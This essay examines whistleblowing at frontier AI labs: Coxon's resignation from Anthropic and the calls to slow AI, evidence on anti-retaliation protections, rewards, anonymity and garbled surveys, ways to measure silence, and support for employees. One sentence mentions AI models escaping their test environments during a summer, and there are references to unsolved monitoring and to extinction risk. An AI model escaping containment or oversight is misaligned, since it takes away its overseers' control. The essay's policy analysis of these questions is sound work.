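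Because his stay was short, he also gave up less. Anthropic's equity starts to vest after six months, and he left two months before then, so he received none. That answers the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic's shares before its stock-market listing. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

Several lab leaders called for a slowdown around the same time, and it is easy to assume that Coxon prompted them. The order of events doesn't support this for all of them:

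- 28 July: Coxon, Amodei and Pachocki are among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 6 September: Pachocki publishes an essay saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.
- 8 September: *The Wall Street Journal* publishes its interview with Coxon, and 18 minutes later he starts posting. Nolan dates the posts to the day before, but most reports agree on the 8th.
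- By 9 September: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees in public and puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who also leads a team there, writes that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".
- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk back the call.
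- 13 September: Amodei tells CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

Pachocki's essay came before the resignation, so Coxon can't have caused it. Amodei's came four days after the resignation, but Amodei had already signed the July letter and urged the industry to slow down. An essay with support from three rival chief executives probably took more than four days to arrange, though Coxon's posts may have affected its timing or tone. The break-in at Hugging Face could explain the letter, both essays and the resignation. Dated drafts of Amodei's essay would help show whether Coxon influenced it, but none are public.

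Coxon's direct effect on his colleagues is much clearer. Hubinger and Marks, both current employees, replied to him publicly under their own names and confirmed what he said about beliefs inside the company. paddo thinks this confirmation is why the posts spread so far. Coxon credits their timing, after a summer in which AI models escaped their test environments. He had also arranged press coverage in advance, which is normal for someone who wants to be heard but makes the reaction less spontaneous than it looked.

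Amodei agreed with Coxon only in part. Coxon suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Senator Bernie Sanders supported Coxon and wanted a law to pause development, but he had been working on a bill to do this since before the resignation.

Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon failed to tell people what to do about the danger. This is a little unfair, since Coxon proposed a ban and urged researchers to call for different conditions. But an ordinary reader could do little with either suggestion, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was resisting any moves to restrict AI.

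### What two collections of cases can show

AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, of which 16 are anonymous. The six named cases are those of Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories, Haugen, Krupski, Jones, and two former Google employees, Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru. Poulson spent about a month asking Google about Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and campaigned against it. Google later dropped the project. Gebru lost her job in a dispute over research on the risks of AI. Afterwards, 7,000 people signed an open letter and Google changed how it organised its ethics work.

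In all six named cases, people tried internal channels first, then went outside, and the company changed something. Three of the six went on to found organisations that work on AI accountability. These results are encouraging, but AIWI relied on public information and didn't ask the companies for their side. Most of the six also weren't warning about catastrophe at a frontier lab.

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. They give a range where the facts were unclear. For example, retaliation definitely happened in 17 cases and may have happened in three more.

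| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
| --- | --- |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |

The third row doesn't establish that an employee faces a 60% risk of retaliation, because both collections contain only cases that became known. Retaliation helps to make a case known, since a dismissal or a lawsuit gives journalists a story. In an invented example, 1,000 people report something outside their company. Nine hundred do so quietly, and 5% of them suffer retaliation. The other 100 become well known, and 60% of them suffer it. A study of only the well-known cases would find a rate of 60%, but the rate for the whole group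 would be 10.5%. The bias could also go the other way if companies pay people they have punished to keep quiet.

Selection bias also affects the success stories. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they included only successful reports and have no cases where a report changed nothing or where nobody spoke up. AIWI's finding that every named case led to some change has the same weakness, since complaints that companies ignored are less likely to be collected.

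The finding that people raise concerns internally before going outside is more reliable, because it concerns the order of steps within each case. Beri and Baker also point to another study, less biased towards famous people, that found the same pattern. But about 80% of their cases involved continuing wrongdoing, which typically lasted around three years, so people had time to try one recipient after another. An engineer with nine days before a launch does not have time to do the same.

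### When is public disclosure justified?

In the 1980s the philosopher Richard De George proposed a widely used test. Going public is permissible if the company's product or policy will do serious harm and the employee has told a superior and then tried every internal procedure, up to the board. It becomes a duty if the employee also has evidence that would convince an impartial observer, and good reason to think that going public will lead to the necessary change.

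Requiring employees to exhaust internal channels first protects companies from accusations that a short conversation could have cleared up. Applied strictly, it would also let a company prevent outside disclosure by delaying its internal process. The Right to Warn signatories accepted a version of this rule, agreeing to use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. A reasonable exception would cover cases where the harm would occur before the process ends, or where the person running the process made the disputed decision.

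Proportionality matters at least as much. The employee has to weigh the harm disclosure might prevent against the harm it might do, and reveal no more than necessary. In an invented example, the engineer thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and that publishing the test report has a 10% chance of preventing this. The expected benefit of publishing is $1 million. If the report also explains how to get hacking tools out of the model, and so publishing it adds a 5% chance of a $100 million attack, the expected harm is $5 million. On these figures, publishing the report would be wrong. Saying publicly that the lab allowed only nine days for testing might achieve most of the benefit with very little of the security risk, although it could still breach the engineer's contract.

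This reasoning fails when the feared harm is human extinction. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate could justify almost any disclosure, because even a tiny chance of preventing extinction would outweigh a stolen trade secret or a serious cyberattack. Requiring convincing evidence is a useful check on this, which is a good reason to extend the requirement even to permissible disclosures when they include dangerous information. A warning like Coxon's needs much less justification, since it contains nothing attackers can use and readers can judge the argument for themselves.

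Critics of public disclosure also argue that no one elected the employee to decide what the public should know. But no one elected the company's executives either, and the people who would be harmed have a strong claim to hear about it. The argument is stronger against publishing technical secrets than against telling a regulator, who has legal authority to weigh the risks.

Michael Davis, another philosopher, objected in the 1990s that De George's test puts too much weight on preventing harm, which whistleblowers often fail to do. Davis based the duty to speak out on complicity, arguing that people have it when their own work contributes to a serious wrong. On this view, an engineer who signed a misleading test report has a stronger duty to correct it than a colleague who only heard about it. Resigning would end the engineer's future involvement but leave the report uncorrected.

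### Does resignation remove the wrong people?

An organisation can lose its best critics when they resign, as Hirschman warned, and the people who remain at a lab may be more willing to take risks. People who resign also lose access to information, and their knowledge soon goes out of date in a field that changes every few months. A public warning can therefore be much more useful just after a resignation than a year later.

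How much a lab loses when someone leaves depends on that person's job. An evaluator's departure shrinks the safety team. Coxon helped make models more capable, so his departure removed a conscientious colleague but didn't shrink that team. Someone in his position who stayed would also have kept contributing to work he thought was dangerous.

Resignation makes most sense when the employee objects to the whole enterprise, has little influence over it, and can say more from outside. It makes less sense for the evaluation engineer, who objects to one launch and may be the best person to improve the next test. The engineer could refuse to sign the test report or ask to move to other work, and resign only if the lab insisted on a false statement.

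Employees can also speak publicly without resigning, as Hubinger and Marks did. People took them seriously partly because they still had jobs to lose. But both lead teams, and within days Anthropic's chief executive publicly agreed with much of what they had endorsed. A junior engineer who contradicted the company about a particular launch would take a bigger risk.

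## How to tell whether protections reduce silence

Nobody appears to have tested whether any protection makes employees of frontier labs more likely to speak up. The best evidence comes from other workplaces and laboratory games, and most of it counts reports, which measures silence only indirectly. If reports double after a company adds a protection, people may be raising concerns they used to keep to themselves, or they may be making things up.

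### Protection from dismissal

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) used a game to separate these effects. The 600 participants, nearly all students in Hamburg, played in groups of four. In each round, an employer could profit by breaking a rule at a bystander's expense. An employee saw what the employer did and could report a violation to a prosecutor, whether or not one had occurred. The prosecutor decided whether an investigation was worth its cost, and the employer could then dismiss the employee. About half the employees were unproductive. The employer wanted to replace these employees even if they reported nothing, so they had a reason to seek protection.

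| | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Productive employees who reported a real violation | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a real violation | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Productive employees who reported a false one | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a false one | 23% | 81% | 19% |
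| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% | 79% |

Protecting everyone who reported led to many more true reports, but also many more false ones. Some false reports came from productive employees, whom employers almost never dismissed if they stayed silent. Prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports, and employers broke the rule at least as often as before.

Protecting only people with confirmed reports worked better in the game. But Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend it, partly because a real whistleblower could wait a long time for a finding. It would work especially badly at AI labs, since an engineer who warns that the tests were too weak may never get a finding.

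Lab employees would probably lie less often than participants in the game did, because participants had no reputation to lose and the rules treated every report as reasonable. The fall in investigations is more worrying. If a lab strengthens its protections without hiring more investigators, it may receive more true reports but look into each one less carefully.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied real workplaces after large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which led it to find more violations and impose more penalties. The effects were concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely. This is good evidence that fear of dismissal hides real safety problems. It's weaker evidence for anti-retaliation laws, because benefits arrive soon after a dismissal and a lawsuit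 can take years. Higher unemployment benefits would make little difference to the evaluation engineer, who stands to lose $600,000 in unvested shares.

California's SB 53 covers lab staff who manage catastrophic risk but not most of their colleagues, so a researcher could test its effect by comparing how silence changed in the two groups after January 2026. However, this would need a good survey from before that date, and the two groups do different work. California's general whistleblower law also protects both groups when they report lawbreaking, so the comparison would only show what SB 53 added.

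### Cash rewards

Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the US government can keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits. Three appeals-court rulings had made suing more profitable in some districts at different times, so the study could compare those districts with the rest.

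Courts in the affected districts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and a larger share of cases ended in a settlement. Dey and colleagues take the longer investigations as a sign that the information was more valuable. More complicated cases would also take longer, but the rise in settlements makes it unlikely that the rewards mostly attracted worthless claims. Employees were no less likely to report the problem inside the company before suing.

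Rewards can also discourage reporting. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2021) conducted a confidential phone survey asking 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education which of their colleagues had missed work. He randomly offered some of them money for each absent colleague they named. He also varied whether the ministry might see the answers and punish the absentees.

| | No reward | Reward |
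| --- | --- | --- |
| The ministry might punish absent colleagues | 15.2% reported someone | 10.4% |
| The ministry would never see the answers | 6.4% | 12.1% |

Paying people made them more likely to report when reporting couldn't harm their colleagues, but less likely when it could. It didn't make their reports less accurate. In a later survey, 69% of respondents had reservations about paid reporting, compared with 42% for unpaid reporting.

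The two studies are compatible, because suing a company for fraud is very different from informing on a fellow teacher. A lab that wants to pay for safety concerns should therefore pay for finding flaws in tests or safeguards, not for complaints about individuals.

Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay 10% to 30% of any penalty, as the SEC does. Money seems to have motivated only 27% of the whistleblowers they studied, while at least 87% had apparently moral motives, but rewards were rarely available in those cases. A percentage would work badly with small penalties. SB 53 offers no reward, but if it paid 10% to 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million, the engineer would get $100,000 to $300,000, at most half the value of the unvested shares. The same percentage of the $200 million fine that AIWI's proposal could produce would be $20 million to $60 million, which might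 tempt people to let a problem grow before reporting it.

### Anonymity

A promise of anonymity helps only if employees believe it. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites a survey in which 59% of respondents thought their identity would come out even if they reported anonymously. Fiorin promised the Afghan employees confidentiality, but three-quarters still thought reporting a colleague might cause them problems.

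In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested a stronger form of protection on workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. They surveyed 2,245 workers by phone, with a response rate of 63%, and asked whether supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the system recorded a random share of answers as "yes", whatever the person had said. If the answers leaked, a supervisor couldn't tell whether a particular worker had really complained.

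Boudreau and colleagues call this method hard garbling. After subtracting the random "yes" answers, they estimated that it increased reports of physical harassment by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%. Leaving out the worker's team and supervisor had only a weak effect, and so did friendly conversation before the questions. Workers therefore seem to have cared more about being able to deny a complaint than about whether the survey recorded their team.

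The experiment shows that labs may greatly underestimate a sensitive problem if they ask about it directly, even in a survey that promises confidentiality. Garbling is better for measuring a problem than for investigating it, because nobody can fairly discipline a manager over an answer that a computer may have generated. An engineer with a concern about a model still needs a channel that passes on what they wrote.

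### Training

Hospitals have tried to teach staff to speak up, with disappointing results. In a randomised trial published in 2016, Daniel Raemer and colleagues gave some practising anaesthesiologists a workshop on speaking up before a simulated operation in which colleagues did things they should have challenged. The workshop made no significant difference to how they responded. In 2020 Róisín O'Donovan and Eilish McAuliffe reviewed 14 attempts to improve psychological safety or speaking up in healthcare and found mixed results.

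Teaching people what to say does little for someone who already knows what to say but expects trouble for saying it. Training managers to respond well may be more promising, because feeling powerless has a much weaker effect on silence among people who see their supervisor as open to input. That finding doesn't show that training can make supervisors more open, but a lab could test this by training a randomly chosen half of its managers first and comparing silence in their teams with silence in the other teams.

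### Visible follow-up

Heese and Leonelli's preliminary study suggests that people report more when they see a regulator act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, issued press releases about violations when the penalty exceeded a set amount. Places where the penalty fell just above or just below that amount were probably otherwise similar, so Heese and Leonelli could estimate how 554 press releases affected complaints about other nearby employers in the same industry.

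Complaints rose by about 15%, or 0.83 extra complaints per industry and county over six months, and then the increase disappeared. It was concentrated in states with strong unions and in cases where the press release mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme. Complaints did not rise significantly unless the news media covered the release. Publicity apparently worked best where employees already had some protection.

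Inspections also rose by about 14%, and the violations found by 21%, so many of the extra complaints were probably justified. The paper's claim that the press releases prevented 191 injuries is less reliable. Its printed calculation uses an effect of 0.48%, which would give about two injuries. The figure of 191 is correct only if the effect was 48%, which would be very large for a press release.

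Fiorin's experiment suggests the same thing. When employees were offered no reward for reporting, they were more than twice as likely to report a colleague if the ministry might act on the report. Many evidently wanted their reports to have consequences, even though this put their colleagues at greater risk.

A lab could apply this with little effort by telling staff several times a year which concerns people had raised and what the company did about them. If the effect fades as quickly as it did for OSHA, an annual summary would be too infrequent. The lab would need to omit details that identify someone, which would sometimes mean leaving out the most interesting cases.

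### Do more reports mean fewer lawsuits?

The best-known evidence for internal reporting systems, cited by AIWI, is *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020), a study of nearly two million internal reports. An earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), gives the size of the effects by comparing companies one standard deviation apart in how much they used their systems, roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth.

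| Difference at the company that used its system more | Next year | Next three years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

These are correlations, and companies that used their systems heavily also tended to be older, more profitable and better governed. But the study is good evidence against the assumption that many reports are a sign of a bad company. If reports simply reflected the amount of wrongdoing, companies with more reports should have faced more lawsuits.

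Very few of the reports resemble a dispute about an AI model. Stubben and Welch found that 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. The data came from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and benefits from the conclusion that companies should use them more.

### Four measures of a lab's own system

Few reports may mean fear rather than safety, so a board or outside auditor would learn more from these:

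- Silence is the share of staff who saw a serious safety concern in the past year and told nobody who could act on it. Only a survey can measure this.
- Time to a substantive reply runs from the day someone raises a concern to the day they get an answer that deals with it and gives reasons. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count.
- The change rate is the share of reports that altered a decision, for example by adding a test, delaying a launch or correcting a safety report.
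- The career gap compares people who reported with similar colleagues who didn't, one year later. It covers pay, promotion, performance ratings and departures.

Silence can fall because fewer problems arose, so the survey should also ask whether people had a concern. If 25% of respondents had a concern and 10% of respondents had one but told nobody, 40% of those with a concern kept quiet. If the next year's figures were 10% and 5%, the share of all respondents who kept quiet would have halved, but the share among those with a concern would have risen to 50%.

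The median reply time can hide the cases that matter most. If a lab answers nine concerns in five days each and a tenth in 120 days, the median is five days. An auditor should also look at the slowest replies and at how many concerns about a launch the lab answered before the launch.

There is no correct share of reports that should lead to a change, but an outside expert could review some of the reports that led to none and judge whether the lab had good reasons for changing nothing.

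To measure the career gap, a lab could adapt the method of Dey and colleagues, who compared whistleblowers with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. But the study estimated income from the neighbourhood where each person lived, so it would have missed anyone whose pay fell but who didn't move. A lab could measure pay much more accurately from its own records. It should match people on performance ratings from before the report, because a poor rating afterwards may itself be retaliation.

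Counting retaliation complaints does not reliably show whether protections reduce silence. In NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026*, investigators substantiated only 16% of these complaints, compared with a median of 44% for all reports. Many may be unfounded, but retaliation is also hard to prove, and the company is usually investigating itself.

### A hypothetical lab of 4,000 people

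Suppose a lab with 4,000 employees received 40 internal reports last year. The median organisation in NAVEX's data, which covers 4,052 organisations, received 1.65 reports per 100 employees. At that rate, a lab this size would receive 66 reports, so 40 seems well below normal.

The benchmark is less informative than it looks. The rate for all the organisations combined is much higher than the median, at about 3.1 reports per 100 employees, or 123 for a lab this size. The lab may also be counting only hotline reports. If employees took another 30 concerns to managers or HR, counting those would bring the total to 70, slightly above the median, without any change in employees' behaviour. NAVEX warns that benchmarks have no "right" outcomes, and its figures can't be used to determine how many reports should concern AI safety.

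The lab therefore hires an outside firm to survey all 4,000 employees about silence, and 1,600 answer. The firm asks a random half of them directly whether they saw a serious safety concern last year and told nobody who could act on it. Forty of the 800 (5%) say yes.

The other 800 get the same question with garbling, and the firm explains to them how it works. The computer sets exactly 160 answers, chosen at random, to "yes". In total, the firm records 224 "yes" answers. Subtracting the 160 leaves 64 real "yes" answers among the 640 the computer left alone, or 10%. More generally, the firm subtracts the share set to "yes" from the recorded "yes" share, then divides by the share left alone: (28% − 20%) ÷ 80% = 10%.

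The garbled version showed twice as much silence, which suggests that about half the silent employees wouldn't admit it when the firm asked them directly. With this many answers, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, so the true rate of silence among the kind of people who answer surveys is probably between 8% and 12%.

The 2,400 people who didn't answer add much more uncertainty, because they may have had nothing to report or been too afraid to take part.

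| Silence among the 2,400 who didn't answer | Silent employees in the whole lab | Share of all staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 160 | 4% |
| 5% | 280 | 7% |
| 10% | 400 | 10% |
| 20% | 640 | 16% |

The firm could narrow this range by choosing 200 of the non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them. But even the lowest row gives 160 silent employees, compared with six safety reports, so the board would have good reason to investigate without knowing which row was right.

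The other measures involve far fewer people. If one of the six safety reports changed a decision, the change rate is 17%, but the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. For the career gap, suppose 20 people reported under their own names and the auditor matched each with three colleagues. A year later, five of the 20 reporters (25%) and six of the 60 colleagues (10%) have left. The gap is 15 points, but the margin of error runs from 5 points in the reporters' favour to 35 points against them. The lab would need several years of data, or data pooled with other labs, to tell retaliation from chance. Meanwhile, the auditor should ask the five why they left.

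Results for single teams are even less reliable. If three members of an evaluation team say they had a concern and one of them told nobody, the silence rate among those with a concern is 33%, with a plausible range of 1% to 91%. Publishing the figure could also expose the person who kept quiet.

Small numbers also limit what a lab can learn from changing its system. Suppose it trains half its managers and hopes that silence in their teams will fall from 10% to 7%. It would need about 1,350 answers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting this, even without garbling, but it got only 1,600 in total. A fall from 10% to 5% would need about 430 from each half. The lab could therefore detect a large improvement but would probably miss a modest one, so a statistically insignificant result wouldn't prove that the training had failed.

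### How targets distort the figures

Many executive teams have a goal of zero reports, according to NAVEX. A company can easily achieve this by not telling employees about the reporting system or by making them uncomfortable using it. In a 2014 survey that NAVEX cites, nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing. At the hypothetical lab, a manager with this goal could treat a fall from 40 reports to 20 as a success even though silence had doubled.

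A target for closing cases faster has similar problems. Suppose six of a lab's cases take 20 days to close and the other four take 60, for an average of 36 days. If the compliance team relabels the four slow ones as "general feedback", the average falls to 20 without anyone working faster. The team could also start the clock late, close vague reports without asking questions, or send a quick reply that doesn't address the concern. Complex safety concerns would suffer most, because they take the longest to investigate.

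Slower case closure isn't always bad. The median closure time in NAVEX's data rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, and NAVEX can't tell whether this reflects more complex cases, staff cuts or extra checking of work by AI tools. A lab that started investigating properly would probably take longer to close cases at first.

Even the better measures can become misleading once someone's bonus depends on them. Managers could pressure staff to give reassuring answers in the survey, or count a corrected typo as a changed decision. The board could reduce this risk by not tying bonuses to the measures and by having an outside auditor collect the data. The auditor should also reopen a random sample of closed cases and ask the people who reported them whether the reply dealt with their concern.

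## Supporting employees during and after a safety dispute

Even a fair procedure can leave an evaluation engineer overruled, exhausted and unsure whether to stay. Hospitals and the military have tried several ways of helping people in a similar position, with modest results. Nonprofits offer legal, financial and technical help to AI insiders. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this support helps employees of frontier labs.

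### Moral distress consultation

In a moral distress consultation, trained people from outside a team help it work out what is stopping it from doing what it thinks is right. Amos, Whitehead and Epstein (2024), in *Moral Distress Consultation Services*, describe how this works at two American hospitals, which started their services in 2006 and 2015:

1. Any member of staff can request a consultation at any hour through a pager.
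2. Two consultants with experience in clinical ethics meet the team for an hour. One leads the discussion and the other takes notes.
3. They explain moral distress, then ask what is causing it and which barriers prevent the team from acting.
4. The group suggests ways round each barrier, such as regular meetings between doctors and nurses, or an appeal to senior management.
5. The person who asked for the meeting receives a summary. Nothing goes into a patient's record.

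By June 2023 the two services had held 256 consultations, or about ten a year each. The ten consultants whom Amos and colleagues interviewed thought the meetings helped staff feel heard and sometimes led to policy changes. Similarly, hospital staff interviewed for *The VALUE Study* (2026) said that ordinary ethics consultation shared the burden of hard decisions and made them feel less alone.

But the consultants were judging their own service, and neither hospital tracks whether anyone carries out the agreed plans. One consultant wished leaders would stop seeing the participants as "whiners or complainers", so asking for help may carry some of the same stigma as complaining.

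A lab could copy the format without giving the consultants any test results. The engineer's team might conclude that the main barrier was its inability to ask for a later launch date, and propose giving its head that right. The lab should then name someone to answer the proposal by a fixed date, which would avoid the hospitals' main omission.

### Does any of this reduce distress?

Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, reviewed 32 studies. Thirteen tested education and nine tested ethics discussions or consultation. Only 21 studies measured moral distress directly in a way that allowed a conclusion:

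| Type of study | Number | Found a clear reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison group, but no randomisation | 5 | 1 |
| No comparison group | 12 | 5 |

Of the 13 studies without a clear reduction, eight found no change, four had mixed results and one found an increase. The studies without a comparison group are hard to interpret, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst and many would have improved anyway. Of the nine with a comparison group, six found no change, including the only trial that randomised whole groups of staff rather than individuals. *Evaluation of Interventions to Address Moral Distress* (Wocial, Miller and colleagues, 2023), which tested a two-phase programme of ethics discussions, seems to be another of the six.

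There is even less evidence on ethics rounds, in which staff from several professions discuss difficult cases together. Lang-Illievich and colleagues classed only one study as testing interprofessional rounds, and it isn't among the eight that found a reduction.

If institutional constraints cause moral distress, removing them is the obvious remedy, but only one of the 32 studies mainly tried to do this. In that study, a hospital let nurses request a palliative care consultation without waiting for a doctor. Only one other study tested a structural change, and neither is among the eight that found a clear reduction in moral distress, so the case for changing who has authority rests more on theory than on trials. Lang-Illievich and colleagues also excluded staffing changes that nobody had linked to moral distress, some of which may well have helped.

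### The dispute over resilience training

Resilience training teaches people to cope with stress, often through mindfulness exercises. Critics object that it treats the employee for a fault of the organisation. For example, it doesn't give more time to an engineer who has nine days for six weeks of testing. *Caring for Caregivers*, a review of moral injury in teams that treat burns, supports part of this objection. It cites several reviews which found that even more targeted help has limited effect when staffing is unsafe.

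Training could also do harm if it reduced distress too much. Epstein and Hamric expected some distressed people to become numb to moral problems, and their lower distress scores on a survey would look like an improvement.

Resilience training seems worth offering, because faults in an organisation can take years to fix and people need help in the meantime. The nurses who looked after Mr Jones could not wait for a new policy on sedation. An engineer who is sleeping badly will probably also argue less well. But training is cheap and visible, so a lab may offer it and do nothing else. The evidence doesn't support that approach either. Lang-Illievich and colleagues found only two studies built mainly around resilience or mindfulness, and only one reported a reduction in moral distress. A lab that offers such training should say at the same time what it is doing about the cause of the distress.

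### Therapies for moral injury

Adaptive disclosure is a talking therapy for service members and veterans with PTSD. In standard cognitive therapies, the therapist often questions whether patients are as responsible as they believe. In adaptive disclosure, the therapist accepts that the patient may really have done something wrong, then asks what the patient can do about it.

The patient imagines describing what happened to a forgiving person whose moral judgement they respect, such as a relative. In later sessions, the patient speaks that person's reply aloud. If the patient did wrong, the reply often includes disappointment, but also advice to make amends. If someone betrayed the patient, the reply tends to express anger on the patient's behalf and a wish that the patient will let good things happen to them again. A newer version of the therapy adds letter-writing, meditation and more homework.

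The first trial of adaptive disclosure, in 2012, had 44 marines and sailors and no comparison group. Their symptoms of PTSD and depression fell substantially, and 75% completed the treatment. *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment, versus cognitive-processing therapy* (Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem and colleagues, 2021) then found it no less effective than an established treatment. It took eight sessions instead of twelve, though each was half an hour longer.

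Litz, Yeterian and colleagues (2024) gave the newer version of adaptive disclosure a harder test in *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning*. They randomly assigned 174 veterans to it or to present-centred therapy, which helps people solve current everyday problems without going back over the trauma. At the end of treatment, the adaptive disclosure group had improved more in PTSD symptoms and in how well they functioned at work, with friends and at home. They showed no significant advantage on anger, aggression or drinking.

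The advantages were gone at the three- and six-month follow-ups. However, only 84 of the 174 veterans completed the six-month assessment, so the later results are not very precise.

A related therapy, for veterans distressed by having killed someone in war, focuses on self-forgiveness and moral repair. *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, 2026) compared it with present-centred therapy in 100 veterans. Those who received the self-forgiveness therapy did better on one of the two main measures at the end of treatment, and on symptoms of PTSD and moral injury. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment*, a review of 35 studies, includes a study of group therapy for 33 veterans, whose moral injury scores improved but then worsened.

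These treatments are reasonable for veterans with PTSD, but most lab employees who lose an argument about a launch won't have PTSD. Their emphasis on making amends may still be useful. For example, an engineer who regrets signing a misleading test report could ask the lab to correct it.

### Lawyers and money

AIWI's *Contact Hub* lists organisations that support whistleblowers, with their fees, specialities and the countries they cover. Most charge nothing. The list includes Whistleblower Aid, which represented Frances Haugen, and Protect, which advises on about 3,000 cases a year in the United Kingdom. AIWI will help employees choose an organisation, but warns them not to describe their concern, because a court could later order AIWI to disclose the conversation. Conversations with a lawyer generally have much stronger protection.

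Retaliation cases commonly cost between $20,000 and $200,000 in legal fees, according to AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees*. The guide describes three organisations that give grants as well as free legal advice. Each decides which cases to take and how much to pay.

| | LASST | Psst.org | The Signals Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fees for outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Other legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
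| Living costs during a case | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Help with changing career | No | Yes | Yes |
| Area | Legal issues in the US | Global, though the Contact Hub lists only the US and UK | Global |

LASST (Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology) is a fund that specialises in AI safety. Employees, contractors and other insiders don't have to prove financial need, according to AIWI's profile of the fund, *LASST*. But LASST prefers to pay costs after they arise, so an applicant should ask early whether it would pay in advance.

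It is unclear whether the LASST fund is still open. AIWI listed it in July 2026, but the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last changed in April, marks it as inactive. Either page could be out of date, so employees can't count on the fund to pay if they resign or make a disclosure.

The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017, including Mark MacGann of Uber. It took about 40 cases in the year before AIWI wrote its profile, a third of them in technology. It can provide lawyers, psychological support, help with the media and safe housing, but it can't cover long-term living expenses. That limit matters for people like Lukasz Krupski, who won his cases against Tesla but remains out of work.

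Only three of the six named insiders whose cases AIWI published are known to have had legal support. AIWI thinks the true number is probably higher because not everyone discloses it.

### How Psst matches people with the same concern

Psst.org tries to help insiders who are reluctant to speak up first. An insider can talk to one of its lawyers immediately, or put information into an encrypted "safe" and wait. If they wait, the lawyers contact them only when another person deposits a similar concern, according to AIWI's *Psst*. The two can then decide whether to come forward together.

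The Applied Social Media Lab at Harvard designed the system behind the safe and worked on a way for insiders to prove where they work without revealing anything else about themselves. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that she wanted a secure language model to do the matching, so that no human would read a deposit before there was a match. By May 2026, Psst was asking depositors a few questions to help its lawyers decide whether to decrypt the deposited information.

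Matching works only if enough people use the safe. Suppose the engineer and eight other evaluators saw the same test result, and each of the eight has an independent 5% chance of making a deposit. There is only a 34% chance that at least one of them will, and that deposit may come after the launch. A match would make the concern harder to dismiss as one person's grudge, but the lab would still have only nine suspects. With nine days left, the engineer should ask for a lawyer instead of waiting for a match.

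### Putting a question to independent experts

AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched its anonymous question service, Third Opinion, in December 2024. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) explains that insiders had no safe way to check their judgement, because asking a friend or contacting an expert directly could expose them.

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes how an employee can put a question to outside experts. The employee uses the Tor browser, which hides their location, to send AIWI a question that contains no confidential information and doesn't identify the company. AIWI helps refine the question, often in an anonymous call, and then finds suitable experts who have no significant ties to the company. Before they see the question, the experts agree to keep it confidential. AIWI passes their answers to the employee and can relay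 further questions.

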